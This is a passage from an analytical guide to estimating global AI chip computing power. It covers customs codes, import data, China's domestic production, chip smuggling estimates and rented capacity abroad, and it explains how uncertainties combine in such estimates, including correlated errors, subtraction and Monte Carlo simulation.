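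Custom chips have the opposite effect. Epoch AI's median price for the TPUv7 works out to $5,100 per H100-equivalent, less than a fifth of the H100's price. A region where Google installs its TPUs therefore gets much more computing power than its spending would suggest, and a split based on Nvidia's revenue leaves out those TPUs entirely.

### Following the chips through customs

Customs records track the movement of goods across borders, which company accounts do not. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so an estimator can trace exports from Taiwan to the countries where they arrive. The difficulty is recognising the chips in the records.

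Customs offices sort goods with the Harmonized System, a list of codes whose first six digits have the same meaning in nearly every country. Nvidia puts its servers under 8471.50 and its GPUs under 8473.30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. The article notes that these codes don't distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops, and 8473.30 covers computer parts in general. The United States has a ten-digit code for GPUs, 8473.30.1180, but some countries don't publish figures in that much detail, so *GPU Market December 2024* (2024), a survey of the trade, uses the six-digit code. Even the ten-digit code doesn't separate data-centre chips from gaming cards, because both are GPUs.

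Other analysts use different trade codes and get very different results. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade-data site OEC, uses 8542.31, the code for processor and controller chips, to represent AI chips, and 8471.80 to represent servers. World imports in 2023 were $304 billion under the chip code and $35 billion under the server code. Nvidia's total data-centre revenue in the year to January 2024 was $47.5 billion. The chip code is far too broad because it also covers processors for phones, cars and ordinary computers, and the server code appears to miss many AI servers.

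Where a customs office publishes quantities or weights as well as values, an estimator can partly correct for this by keeping only consignments with a high value per unit or per kilogram, since an AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and a laptop costs hundreds. This filter is less good at separating loose GPUs from other costly parts.

*Trade in AI-Related Products*, a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, uses a language model to identify which ten-digit US trade codes cover goods used to build or run AI infrastructure. Those goods made up 23% of US imports in 2025. Imports of them had grown 73% since 2023, compared with 3% for all other imports. This is good evidence that the United States is importing large amounts of AI hardware, but the category is much wider than AI chips, so the figures can't be converted into a number of H100-equivalents.

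The paper also finds that Mexico is a key trading partner for these goods in both directions, and that Mexico and Taiwan together account for about half of all US trade in them. Two-way trade of this kind is what one would expect if parts go to Mexico for assembly and come back inside finished machines. An estimator who added up imports would count such parts twice. If 100 GPUs arrive in the United States from Taiwan, and 60 of them go to Mexico and return in servers, gross imports are 160. The right quantity is

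chips added in a country = imports − exports + domestic production − domestic production still unsold.

For most countries the last two terms are zero, but for China they are not.

### Epoch AI's import data

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Imports* dataset, published in October 2026 and updated on 12 November, combines customs records from around the world with domestic production figures. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China.

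The US share has risen steeply, which the average does not show. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces the Epoch figures, puts it at 60 to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. An estimator should start from 78% to divide up this year's shipments and from 72% to divide up the installed base.

The H20 effect also appears over a longer period. The Taiwanese outlet Yam News' *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026) reports that China received about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% of the computing power. The average chip that went to China was therefore about half as fast as the average chip that went elsewhere. This ratio is higher than the H20's 0.15, probably because the total also includes Huawei's chips and the faster Nvidia chips that China could still buy in 2022 and 2023.

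Import data don't always show where servers end up, because a server that enters a country can leave it again, and not every departure is recorded. Comparing the importing country's records with the exporting country's can sometimes reveal unrecorded shipments. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference could be AI servers.

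Such gaps can also arise without smuggling. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they believe the goods are going. A Malaysian server that passes through a third port can therefore appear in China's figures as an import from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's figures as an export to China. A gap of more than six to one is large for that explanation alone, but Juniewicz says only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling. If the missing servers had the same mix of chips and prices as those in the largest US criminal case, described below, they would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

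### Surveys of data centres

Another way to locate servers is to look for the buildings that house them. Epoch AI's 2025 survey of AI supercomputers collected public evidence on individual clusters and found that 75% of their computing power was in the United States and 15% was in China. The survey covered an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's total.

With coverage that low, the shares depend heavily on whether sites in every country are equally likely to appear in the survey. If Chinese sites were half as likely as others to appear, correcting for that would raise China's share from 15% to 26% and cut the US share to 65%. If they were twice as likely to appear, China's share would be 8% and the US share 81%. The survey data alone are not enough to choose between these cases. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who charted Epoch AI's cluster data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds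 because coverage is limited and Chinese computing infrastructure is opaque. They left China out of their chart of planned clusters.

The survey's figure for the United States is 75% of computing power in clusters that existed by early 2025. The import data give 60 to 63% for computing power added in 2022 to 2024, so the survey is more than 10 points higher on comparable dates. The 72% from import data is closer to the survey's figure but covers different years. The survey also leaves 10% for the world outside the United States and China, compared with 18% in the import data. Large American clusters attract press coverage that small European or Asian ones do not, which would produce this error.

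| Source | Meaning of "where" | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's earlier accounts (Bullfincher) | Billing address | Year to January 2025 | 47% of revenue | 13% |
| Nvidia | Headquarters of direct customer | Year to January 2026 | 69% of revenue | 9% |
| Epoch AI, five hyperscalers only | Headquarters of owner | End of 2025 | At least 71% of computing power | Not estimated |
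| Epoch AI, *AI Chip Imports* | Place of server | 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% of computing power | About 10% |
| Epoch AI, supercomputer survey | Place of server | Early 2025 | 75% of computing power | 15% |

The third row comes from Epoch AI's estimate that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. All five are American, as are other large owners such as SpaceX, so the US share by owner must be higher than 71%. Because all five also have data centres abroad, the US share by owner should exceed the US share by place, and as far as these figures go, it does.

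For the United States, the import data are the best basis, because they cover far more of the world's hardware than the survey and measure computing power rather than money. IDC puts the US share of server revenue lower, at 67%, but that figure includes servers without AI chips. For China, none of the sources in the table is good enough on its own.

### China: official sales and home production

China's stock includes chips that Nvidia sold legally, chips that Chinese companies designed, and chips that arrived in breach of US export rules. The evidence is strongest for the first group and weakest for the third, but the amounts don't follow the same order.

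Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's official sales to China up to the end of 2025 come to about 400,000 H100-equivalents. It based this on reported revenue for the chips made for the Chinese market, the A800, H800 and H20, and on Nvidia's statements about its A100 sales before the first export controls. The H20 makes up more than half of the total. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion of H20s, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, before the United States restricted them in April 2025.

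Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's Ascend chips to China because it has found no evidence of significant sales abroad. That is reasonable, but the number of Ascends is disputed. The estimates for 2025 described earlier range from the US Commerce Department's 200,000 chips to SemiAnalysis's roughly 800,000. At Epoch AI's conversion rates, 200,000 chips would equal 70,000 to 160,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the mix of models, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 530,000.

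The same dispute affects estimates of how far Huawei trails Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output. If Huawei made 530,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, a hundred times as much would be 53 million, so Nvidia would have to make more than 106 million in 2027 for the claim to hold. That is around ten times what all the designers in Epoch AI's data sold in 2025. The think tank probably started from a much lower figure for Huawei, closer to the Commerce Department's.

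Huawei's output depends on how many working dies its foundry can produce and how much high-bandwidth memory the company can obtain. Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another US think tank, that the yield, or share of dies that work, is 26% at the Chinese foundry SMIC, against 90% at TSMC. An analyst who assumed 40% at SMIC would estimate about 50% more working dies from the same wafers. Heffernan also cites Epoch AI's view that memory is the tighter limit. If that is right, a better yield would not produce more finished chips, and analysts who count wafers will overestimate Huawei's output.

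The conversion to H100-equivalents adds another error. Epoch AI's totals imply that an Ascend 910C is worth roughly 0.8 of an H100. Heffernan reports that CNAS puts the newer Ascend 950 at about half of an H100. Applying the older chip's rate to a 2026 count of Ascend 950s would overstate their computing power by more than half.

One data centre provides a partial check on estimates of Huawei's output. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2. If Colossus 2 has the 550,000 Blackwell chips mentioned earlier, at about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, Horinger has nearly 100,000 H100-equivalents. That would be hard to reconcile with the lowest estimates of Huawei's 2025 output, unless many of the chips date from other years.

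### Chips that arrived in breach of export rules

Nobody records chips smuggled into China as imports of AI hardware, so estimates of their number rely on court documents and news reports. Epoch AI added up the publicly alleged cases of 2024 and 2025 and got about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power. In one, US prosecutors accuse several Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. No court has yet established how many of the servers reached China.

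Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's inspection of its sites found hardware equivalent to about 86,000. Epoch AI includes the missing 50,000, or about 111,000 H100-equivalents, as a possible diversion to China. ChinaTalk reports that US authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation. The gap doesn't show where the missing chips are, and Epoch AI allows that none of them may have reached China.

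To estimate a total from the allegations, Epoch AI has to guess how many cases never came to light. Its median assumption is that reporters and investigators found about a quarter of the chips. It also discounts the allegations for exaggeration and for chips that never arrived, and its median from this method is 530,000, compared with the 1.1 million that comes from simply dividing 282,000 by 0.25. The estimate depends most on the share detected, for which Epoch AI's 90% range is 10 to 80% in the report's main text and 10 to 60% in a footnote. Across the wider range, the same allegations give totals that differ eightfold.

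Epoch AI's other method uses reporters' counts of sellers inside China. It multiplies the number of sellers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sold in a year, from about 200 to 12,000, and adds an allowance for buyers who didn't use sellers. This gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents. Combining the two methods gives 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives reasons to expect that much chip smuggling goes undetected. It cites a long record of Chinese purchases in breach of US controls, few of which led to penalties, and the advantages of US chips over those legally available in China. These arguments concern incentives and don't yield a number. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit trade, counted diverted chips in documents from a six-month period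 and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

The published totals are close to one another, as Epoch AI's comparison shows.

| Estimate | Period | Chips (90% range) | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
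| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Over the two years combined, Epoch AI's chip count is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's, but its computing power is 47% higher. The gap in computing power is larger because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips diverted in 2025 were from the more powerful Blackwell generation, whereas ChinaTalk assumes more H100s. Epoch AI cites the Supermicro indictment and a Financial Times investigation that found Blackwells widely on sale.

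The agreement among the three estimates is weaker support than it looks because they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI's count of sellers follows the CNAS method and uses some of the same numbers. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller handles, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. Epoch AI's tally of court cases is the only large part of the evidence that doesn't derive from CNAS.

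### How much is in China

Epoch AI describes the alleged cases, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, as about a quarter of what China acquired legally or made domestically. That implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from those two sources by the end of 2025. Subtracting Nvidia's official sales leaves about 800,000 from chips made by Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese designers.

| Source of chips, to the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents |
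|---|---|
| Nvidia's official sales | About 400,000 |
| Chinese designers | About 800,000 |
| Diverted chips | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |
| Total in China | About 1.9 million (1.5–2.8 million) |

The range for the total reflects only uncertainty about diverted chips. China's share of a world total of about 20 million is 9%, with a range of 7 to 14%. The middle of that range agrees with the import data, though Epoch AI contributed to both.

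Uncertainty about diverted chips affects the estimate of China's share more than uncertainty about Huawei does, despite the public argument over Huawei. If the Commerce Department's 2025 count for Huawei were right, China's share would fall by about two percentage points. Moving from the bottom to the top of the range for diverted chips changes it by nearly seven. An estimator with limited time should therefore focus on diverted chips, even though evidence on Huawei is easier to find.

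Some published figures for China leave out the diverted chips. Epoch AI doesn't model them in its data on who owns AI chips, so they remain in the totals of owners elsewhere, most likely in its "Other" category. Anyone who takes China's holdings from that dataset gets the 1.2 million figure rather than the 1.9 million.

Legal sales could raise China's total in 2026. In January the United States began to allow exports of the H200 to China case by case, capped at half the number bought for US use (CNAS 2026). The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit up to a million chips. At one H100-equivalent each, a million chips would equal about half of China's total at the end of 2025. But fewer may be delivered. Heffernan cites a Reuters report that Chinese regulators have told data-centre projects with state funding to use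 only domestic chips, and Jensen Huang said in May that Nvidia had largely conceded the Chinese market. Adding a million H200s to China's total because the rule allows them would therefore be a serious mistake.

### Computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad

All of these figures describe hardware located in China. ChinaTalk estimates that, as of November 2026, hardware rented abroad supplies roughly a fifth of the computing power available to Chinese companies. Its April estimate was over a third, but the drop is at least partly due to a new estimation model. For clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, ChinaTalk estimates that a third of the computing power is rented abroad, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

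Much of this hardware is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. By ChinaTalk's count of Epoch AI's data, sites in Johor and in Batam, Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. These chips belong to Malaysia and Indonesia in a table by server location, but a table by user would add them to China's total, an increase equal to more than a third of the computing power China had at home at the end of 2025.

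ChinaTalk's numbers are hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's. If 1.2 million is a fifth of the total, Chinese companies have about 6 million H100-equivalents, of which 4.8 million would be in China. That is two and a half times the 1.9 million calculated above for ten months earlier. Growth during 2026 explains some of the difference, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia this year, so domestic production is unlikely to explain all of it. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative, and its estimate of the rented amount, which is based on identifiable buildings, is more trustworthy than its total.

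A new US rule may eventually improve the evidence. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power. Shipments of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the shipments every month. These reports would show how many chips American companies send to the countries where Chinese tenants rent most, but they go to the Commerce Department, which doesn't have to publish them. The rule doesn't currently cover data centres inside the United States, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Virginia still count as American computing power in every dataset described here.

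## How the errors combine

An estimate of computing power can have half a dozen uncertain inputs, and the estimator usually has some idea of how wrong each one could be. The error in the result depends on the size of those errors and on whether they share a cause. If the assumed price of a chip is off by about the same percentage in every quarter, adding up the quarters does not reduce the percentage error, but a growth rate calculated from them can be almost unaffected.

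### Multiplying and dividing

An input is "uncertain by a factor of 1.2" here if its 90% range runs from the central value divided by 1.2 to the central value times 1.2. Revenue-based counts multiply and divide such inputs, and taking logarithms turns this into adding and subtracting. The usual statistical rule for sums then applies:

variance of ln(result) = sum of the variances of ln(each input) + 2 × sum of the covariances of each pair.

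The variance measures how widely a quantity spreads. The covariance measures how far two errors tend to go the same way, and it is zero when the errors are independent. If the estimator multiplies by one input and divides by the other, the sum subtracts their covariance. For example, the chip count is revenue divided by price, so it is still right if both are 10% too high.

Suppose three inputs are uncertain by factors of 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5. If the inputs follow the distribution described below for prices, the logarithm of each factor can serve as the standard deviation.

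| Factor | Logarithm | Logarithm squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.18 | 0.033 |
| 1.3 | 0.26 | 0.069 |
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.164 |
| Sum | 0.85 | 0.266 |

If the errors are independent, the squares of their logarithms add, giving 0.266. The square root of that is 0.516, so the combined error is a factor of e^0.516, or about 1.7. If the errors all push the result the same way, the factors multiply, and 1.2 × 1.3 × 1.5 is about 2.3. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the combined factor is about 2.0.

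If the errors are independent, the worst input accounts for 62% of the variance, so refining an input that is already good helps little. Learning the exact value of the best input would reduce the result's error factor only from 1.68 to 1.62, whereas reducing the worst input's error factor from 1.5 to 1.3 would lower the result's to 1.51.

The same arithmetic shows how much of a published interval comes from one input. For the third quarter of 2024, Epoch AI's interval for Nvidia's H100 and H200 is equivalent to a factor of 1.17 either way. The price range for that year, $25,000 to $32,000, is equivalent to a factor of 1.13. If the price range is also a 90% range, price accounts for about 60% of the variance, and all the other inputs together contribute a factor of about 1.11.

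Some covariances are necessarily negative because Nvidia's revenue is a fixed sum, so any money wrongly assigned to one generation of chips is missing from another. In the earlier example, shifting $1 billion from Hopper to Blackwell lowers the total by only 12,000 chips and raises the total computing power by about 29,000 H100-equivalents, because each Blackwell counts as 2.5. A bad split between generations therefore distorts either total less than it distorts the count for one generation.

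### Errors with a common source

An estimator who adds up quarters hopes that mistakes will average out. Take eight quarters with equal sales, each uncertain by 20%. The error of the total is

error of one quarter × √((1 + (n − 1) × ρ) ÷ n),

where n is the number of quarters and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With independent errors (ρ = 0), the total is uncertain by 7%. With fully shared errors (ρ = 1), it is uncertain by 20%, and adding more quarters doesn't help. A correlation of 0.5 gives 15%, so even partly shared errors remove most of the benefit of averaging.

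A price assumption is the most common shared error in chip counts, because the estimator carries it from quarter to quarter. Epoch AI uses one H100 price range for all of 2024. The four quarterly estimates in its table add up to 2.67 million H100s and H200s, but the interval for the year depends on the correlation:

| Assumption | 90% interval for 2024 |
|---|---|
| Errors in the four quarters independent | 2.47–2.91 million |
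| Price error shared, other errors independent | 2.34–3.06 million |
| All errors shared | 2.28–3.14 million |

The middle row uses a correlation of 0.6, the share of variance that came from price in the example above. This is the most realistic of the three values, since any mistake about the 2024 price probably affected the whole year. Epoch AI's table gives no correlations, so anyone who adds up its quarters has to assume one.

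The same error can also affect estimates for different companies' chips. Epoch AI uses the cost of high-bandwidth memory both to estimate the price of a TPU and to work out how much more a GB300 costs than a GB200. If its figure for memory is too low, it will underestimate the prices of the TPU and the GB300 and overestimate how many of each were sold.

Two analysts who rely on one source share its errors, just as estimates for two quarters do when they use one price. Averaging two estimates that are each uncertain by 20% reduces the error to 14% if their errors are independent, but leaves it at 20% if they are identical. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* reports, citing Stanford University's AI Index 2026, that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, and that Nvidia provides over 60% of it, with Google and Amazon holding much of the rest. Epoch AI had already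 published the same growth rate, the same Nvidia share and almost the same description of the remainder. The article doesn't name Epoch AI, but the match is close enough to treat the two as one estimate unless there is evidence that they are independent.

Copying is harder to spot when one dataset is an input to another. To convert OpenAI's electricity capacity into chips, Epoch AI uses its own estimate of the mix of chips Nvidia sold each year. It does the same for part of the fleet of CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips. If the mix has too many Blackwell chips, both companies appear to have more computing power than they do. Comparing their holdings with Nvidia's sales would not reveal the mistake.

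### What is left after subtraction

Suppose the world total is 20 million H100-equivalents, give or take 2 million, and the owners that researchers can identify hold 15 million, give or take 1 million. That leaves 5 million for everyone else. If the two errors are independent, the error of the remainder is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2 million. This is 45% of the remainder, compared with errors of 10% for the total and 7% for the known owners.

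Subtracting a small part of a total adds little error to the result. Epoch AI could subtract a few thousand device chips from Cambricon's sales, or Meta's payments from Broadcom's revenue, without making the result much less accurate. The error becomes a problem when the known part being subtracted is most of the total, as it is in Epoch AI's data on who owns AI chips.

Those data include an "Other" category, which is mostly Nvidia chips and for which Epoch AI has no comprehensive breakdown. Nvidia accounted for over 60% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, or about 12 million. Based on the figures in Epoch AI's ownership methodology, those 12 million divide roughly as follows.

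| Owner of Nvidia chips, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle | 7.2 million | About 60% of the total |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | Its disclosures of chips and power |
| xAI, the AI developer now owned by SpaceX | 0.55 million | Capacity of its data centres |
| Chinese customers, official sales | 0.4 million | Nvidia's sales in China |
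| Everyone else | 3.0 million | Subtraction |

The remainder in the last row is a quarter of the total, which agrees with Epoch AI's description. It depends heavily on the first row. In several quarters Nvidia said that "large cloud service providers" brought in about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI assumes that the phrase excludes Meta. On that reading the five hyperscalers accounted for about 60%. If the phrase included Meta, and the proportion were about half throughout the period, the hyperscalers' share would be about ten points lower and the remainder would be 40% larger. Epoch AI's reading is sensible because Meta doesn't run a large cloud service.

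An error that affects both the total and the part subtracted from it partly cancels. Suppose Nvidia sold 10% more computing power than Epoch AI estimates. The hyperscalers' holdings are estimated as a percentage of the total, so they rise too, to 7.9 million. The other three rows rest mainly on separate evidence and would not change, which leaves 3.5 million for everyone else, a rise of 16%. If the hyperscalers' figure had also been an independent count, the entire 1.2 million increase in the total would have gone into the remainder and raised it by 40%.

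Epoch AI's ownership charts now list diverted chips in China separately. Subtracting them takes another 300,000 to 1.6 million out of the 3 million, leaving 1.4 million to 2.7 million. These belong to smaller cloud companies, national projects outside the United States, and firms such as Tesla, which reported the equivalent of 120,000 H100s in September 2025. A better figure for this group requires counting some part of it. Nvidia's revenue gives some evidence, since "sovereign AI", its name for the national projects, made up 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025, though many of those projects belong to the smaller cloud companies.

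### Drawing the inputs at random

The formulas become awkward when an estimate mixes products with sums, or when some inputs have lopsided ranges. Most estimators then use a Monte Carlo simulation, which goes through the calculation many times with different inputs:

1. Give each input a probability distribution, such as a price with a 90% range of $25,000 to $32,000.
2. Draw one value of each input at random and calculate the number of chips.
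3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Sort the results. The middle one is the central estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles mark the ends of the 90% interval.

Epoch AI's model of CoreWeave uses 10,000 draws, so if the result is uncertain by a factor of 1.7, the median varies by only about 0.4% from one run to the next. More draws would reduce that variation but wouldn't improve the estimate, because the width of the interval comes from uncertainty in the inputs.

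The simulation can also include constraints. For TPUs, Epoch AI draws a share of production for each version, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. A draw that overestimates one version therefore underestimates others, which produces the negative covariance described earlier without a separate calculation.

The modeller has to decide whether the quarters of a year share the same price error. If the program draws one price for all four quarters, they share its error. If it draws a new price for each quarter, most of the error averages out of the annual total. The two versions may differ by only one line of code, and both produce the same quarterly intervals, so readers can't tell from the published quarterly results which one the modeller used.

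Epoch AI draws prices from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the price follows a bell curve. The price can't be negative, and it is as likely to exceed 1.2 times the median as to fall below the median divided by 1.2. Multiplying or dividing log-normal quantities gives another log-normal quantity, so the rule for combining factors is exact. Epoch AI says it chose this distribution because the performance a dollar buys changes exponentially over time. Until January 2026 it used a uniform distribution for AMD's prices, which treats every value in the range as equally likely, and a normal distribution for TPUs. Switching both to log-normal had a minor effect on its results.

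The effect was small because the price ranges are narrow. For the H20's 2024 range of $10,000 to $15,000, the log-normal median is √(10,000 × 15,000), or about $12,250, only 2% below the midpoint. The choice matters far more for a wide range, such as Epoch AI's 10 to 80% for the share of diverted chips that came to light. That range has a log-normal median of 28% and a midpoint of 45%. Dividing the 282,000 H100-equivalents of alleged cases by these shares gives a total of about 1 million using the median or 630,000 using the midpoint, before any other adjustment.

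Wide log-normal ranges also have a mean above their median, because they extend further above the median than below it. The final estimate of diverted chips, for example, has a median of 660,000 and a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If it is roughly log-normal, its mean is about 750,000. Adding up the medians of many such estimates therefore gives a total that is a little too low. For an estimate uncertain by a factor of 1.5, the mean is only about 3% above the median, which most users can ignore.

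### What the intervals leave out

A Monte Carlo interval covers only the uncertainties that the modeller put into it. For example, Epoch AI has unusually direct evidence about CoreWeave, and estimates the company's working fleet at the end of 2025 at 781,000 H100-equivalents, with a narrow 90% range of 758,000 to 805,000, or about 3% either way. The simulation varies Nvidia's sales of each chip, the delay before CoreWeave installs them and the power that each Blackwell chip needs. It assumes, without allowing for error, that CoreWeave buys chips in the same proportions as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and that the power capacity it reports covers only computing equipment, not cooling.

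Epoch AI then checked the result against a data centre in Abilene, Texas, which has about 864 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that rate, CoreWeave's 850 megawatts would hold 734,000. Epoch AI treats this as agreement, which is fair for a rough check, but 734,000 is below the bottom of the interval. The check is also generous, because it applies the ratio from Abilene, a Blackwell site, to CoreWeave's older H100s, which deliver less computing power per megawatt. Counting the roughly 250,000 older chips separately and applying Abilene's ratio only to the 490 megawatts added in 2025 gives about 670,000, though Abilene may have had unused power, which would make its ratio too low. A second check came closer. The model implies revenue of $4.93 billion for 2025 and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion, but the calculation uses assumed rents and assumes that customers used the chips 80% of the time.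 A realistic range for CoreWeave is probably several times wider than 3%.

Leaving out products makes the total too low. Epoch AI left Amazon's Trainium3 out of its estimate for 2025 because the evidence was too thin. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would make about 180,000 Trainium3s that year, or 13% of the number of Trainium2s that Amazon had received. The totals also omit chips from smaller designers, and Epoch AI has no figures for AMD, Amazon or Huawei before 2024. An estimator should correct for these gaps by raising the central figure or stating that the total is a minimum, rather than by widening the interval equally in both directions.

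Coding errors don't show up in an interval either. Epoch AI's program produced medians and percentiles that looked normal while it contained the Nvidia price bug described earlier. The researchers found the bug while rewriting the code. A second person can catch this kind of mistake with little effort by recalculating one quarter by hand, as in the Blackwell example earlier.

Published tables can introduce errors of their own. In the January 2026 edition of Epoch AI's table, the Trainium rows have no interval for the number of chips, and the columns for the lower and upper limits of their power draw contain zeros. For the third quarter of 2025, the table lists 575,000 Trainium2s with a combined power rating of about 290 megawatts but an upper limit of zero. Adding up the upper limits would therefore leave those chips out of the total. The Huawei rows have intervals, but a note beside them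 says, "Don't take them too literally", because there is no revenue model behind them.

### Growth and level

Growth rates are often more reliable than totals from the same data, because a constant percentage bias cancels out. An estimator that overcounts chips by 50% in every quarter still gets the ratio between any two quarters right. Epoch AI's estimate that capacity for agent work grew 4.6 times in a year has a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1, or about 10% either way. Most of its intervals for individual chips and quarters are wider, at a factor of about 1.5 either way.

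If the bias changes over time, it distorts the estimated growth rate. Suppose an estimate is right at the start of a period and 1.5 times too high two years later. The bias has grown by a factor of √1.5, or about 22%, a year. True growth of 2.5 times a year then looks like 3.1 times, and a doubling time of nine months looks like seven and a half.

The measure of agent work shows how this could happen. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, the growth range of 4.2 to 5.1 times reflects uncertainty about shipments and the mix of hardware. It excludes error in the index, which predicted about twice the GB300's real throughput in the test described earlier. If the index overstates every chip's throughput by a factor of two, growth is still 4.6 times. But GB300s and their close relatives made up about 47% of capacity in mid-2026 and almost none a year earlier. If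 the index overstates only their throughput, growth drops to about 3.5 times, well below the range.

Epoch AI has published several growth rates for AI computing power, and they differ mainly because they describe different things.

| What grew | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips, total to date | Since 2019 | 2.3× | 10 months |
| All covered chips, sold each quarter | Since 2022 | 3.3× (2.7–4.1) | 7 months (6–8) |
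| All covered chips, sold each quarter | 2023 | About 6× | Under 5 months |
| All covered chips, sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| All covered chips, total to date | 2025 | 3× | 7.6 months |

The first row comes from an older Epoch AI page that covers only Nvidia. The seven-month figure dates from early 2026, and the nine-month figure, published in October 2026, appears in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

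The estimated doubling time rose from seven months to nine mainly because the two trends cover different periods. Epoch AI fitted the earlier trend to the computing power sold each quarter, which the newer figure also measures, although the earlier page describes its result as growth in "total available computing capacity". The earlier trend includes 2023, when H100 sales took off, and the newer one starts after it. One year of sixfold growth followed by two at 2.5 times averages 3.3 times a year, which is a doubling time of about seven months.

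Nine months lies outside the earlier interval of six to eight months. Epoch AI calculated that interval only from the scatter of the quarterly figures around a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The calculation therefore assumed steady growth since 2022 and left out errors in the quarterly figures.

Part of the earlier growth may also come from a change in coverage. The data include Nvidia from 2022 and Google from late that year, but AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from the start of 2024. Epoch AI expected this to have a minimal effect, saying the three made up less than 10% of production in early 2024. But in the table on the same page, they account for about 25% of the computing power in the first quarter of 2024, so adding them raises the series by a third in a single quarter. A jump of that size near the middle of a series less than four years long could raise the fitted growth rate by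 as much as 12%, from about 2.9 to 3.3. This bias builds up over time. The newer figure avoids it by starting in 2024.

An estimator can avoid the problem by comparing the same companies throughout. For Nvidia and Google alone, the table gives about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022, 534,000 a year later and 1.52 million a year after that. The figure grew 5.9-fold in 2023 and 2.9-fold in 2024, so the slowdown is not an artifact of which companies the data cover.

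For the most recent years, it still matters whether growth is measured in the stock of computing power or in sales. The two grow equally fast when the growth rate is steady, but after a slowdown the stock keeps growing faster than sales for a while. In 2025 the stock grew 3-fold and sales 2.7-fold. The gap is wider for agent work, where the stock grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while the capacity sold in the second quarter was 3.3 times that of a year earlier.

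It is uncertain whether growth is still slowing. Epoch AI finds some sign of a slowdown since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. The computing power that a dollar buys was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as Blackwell took over, so a short period that ends just before a new generation arrives will understate the trend. The latest data cover such a period, because Nvidia had booked no revenue from Rubin, its next generation, by July 2026.

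A small difference in the growth rate becomes a large one in a forecast. Over two years, quarterly sales would grow 10.9-fold at the Stanford report's rate of 3.3 and 6.3-fold at the newer October rate. A forecaster who took the Stanford rate as current would expect over 70% more new computing power in two years' time than one who used the October rate.

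## Setting upper and lower limits

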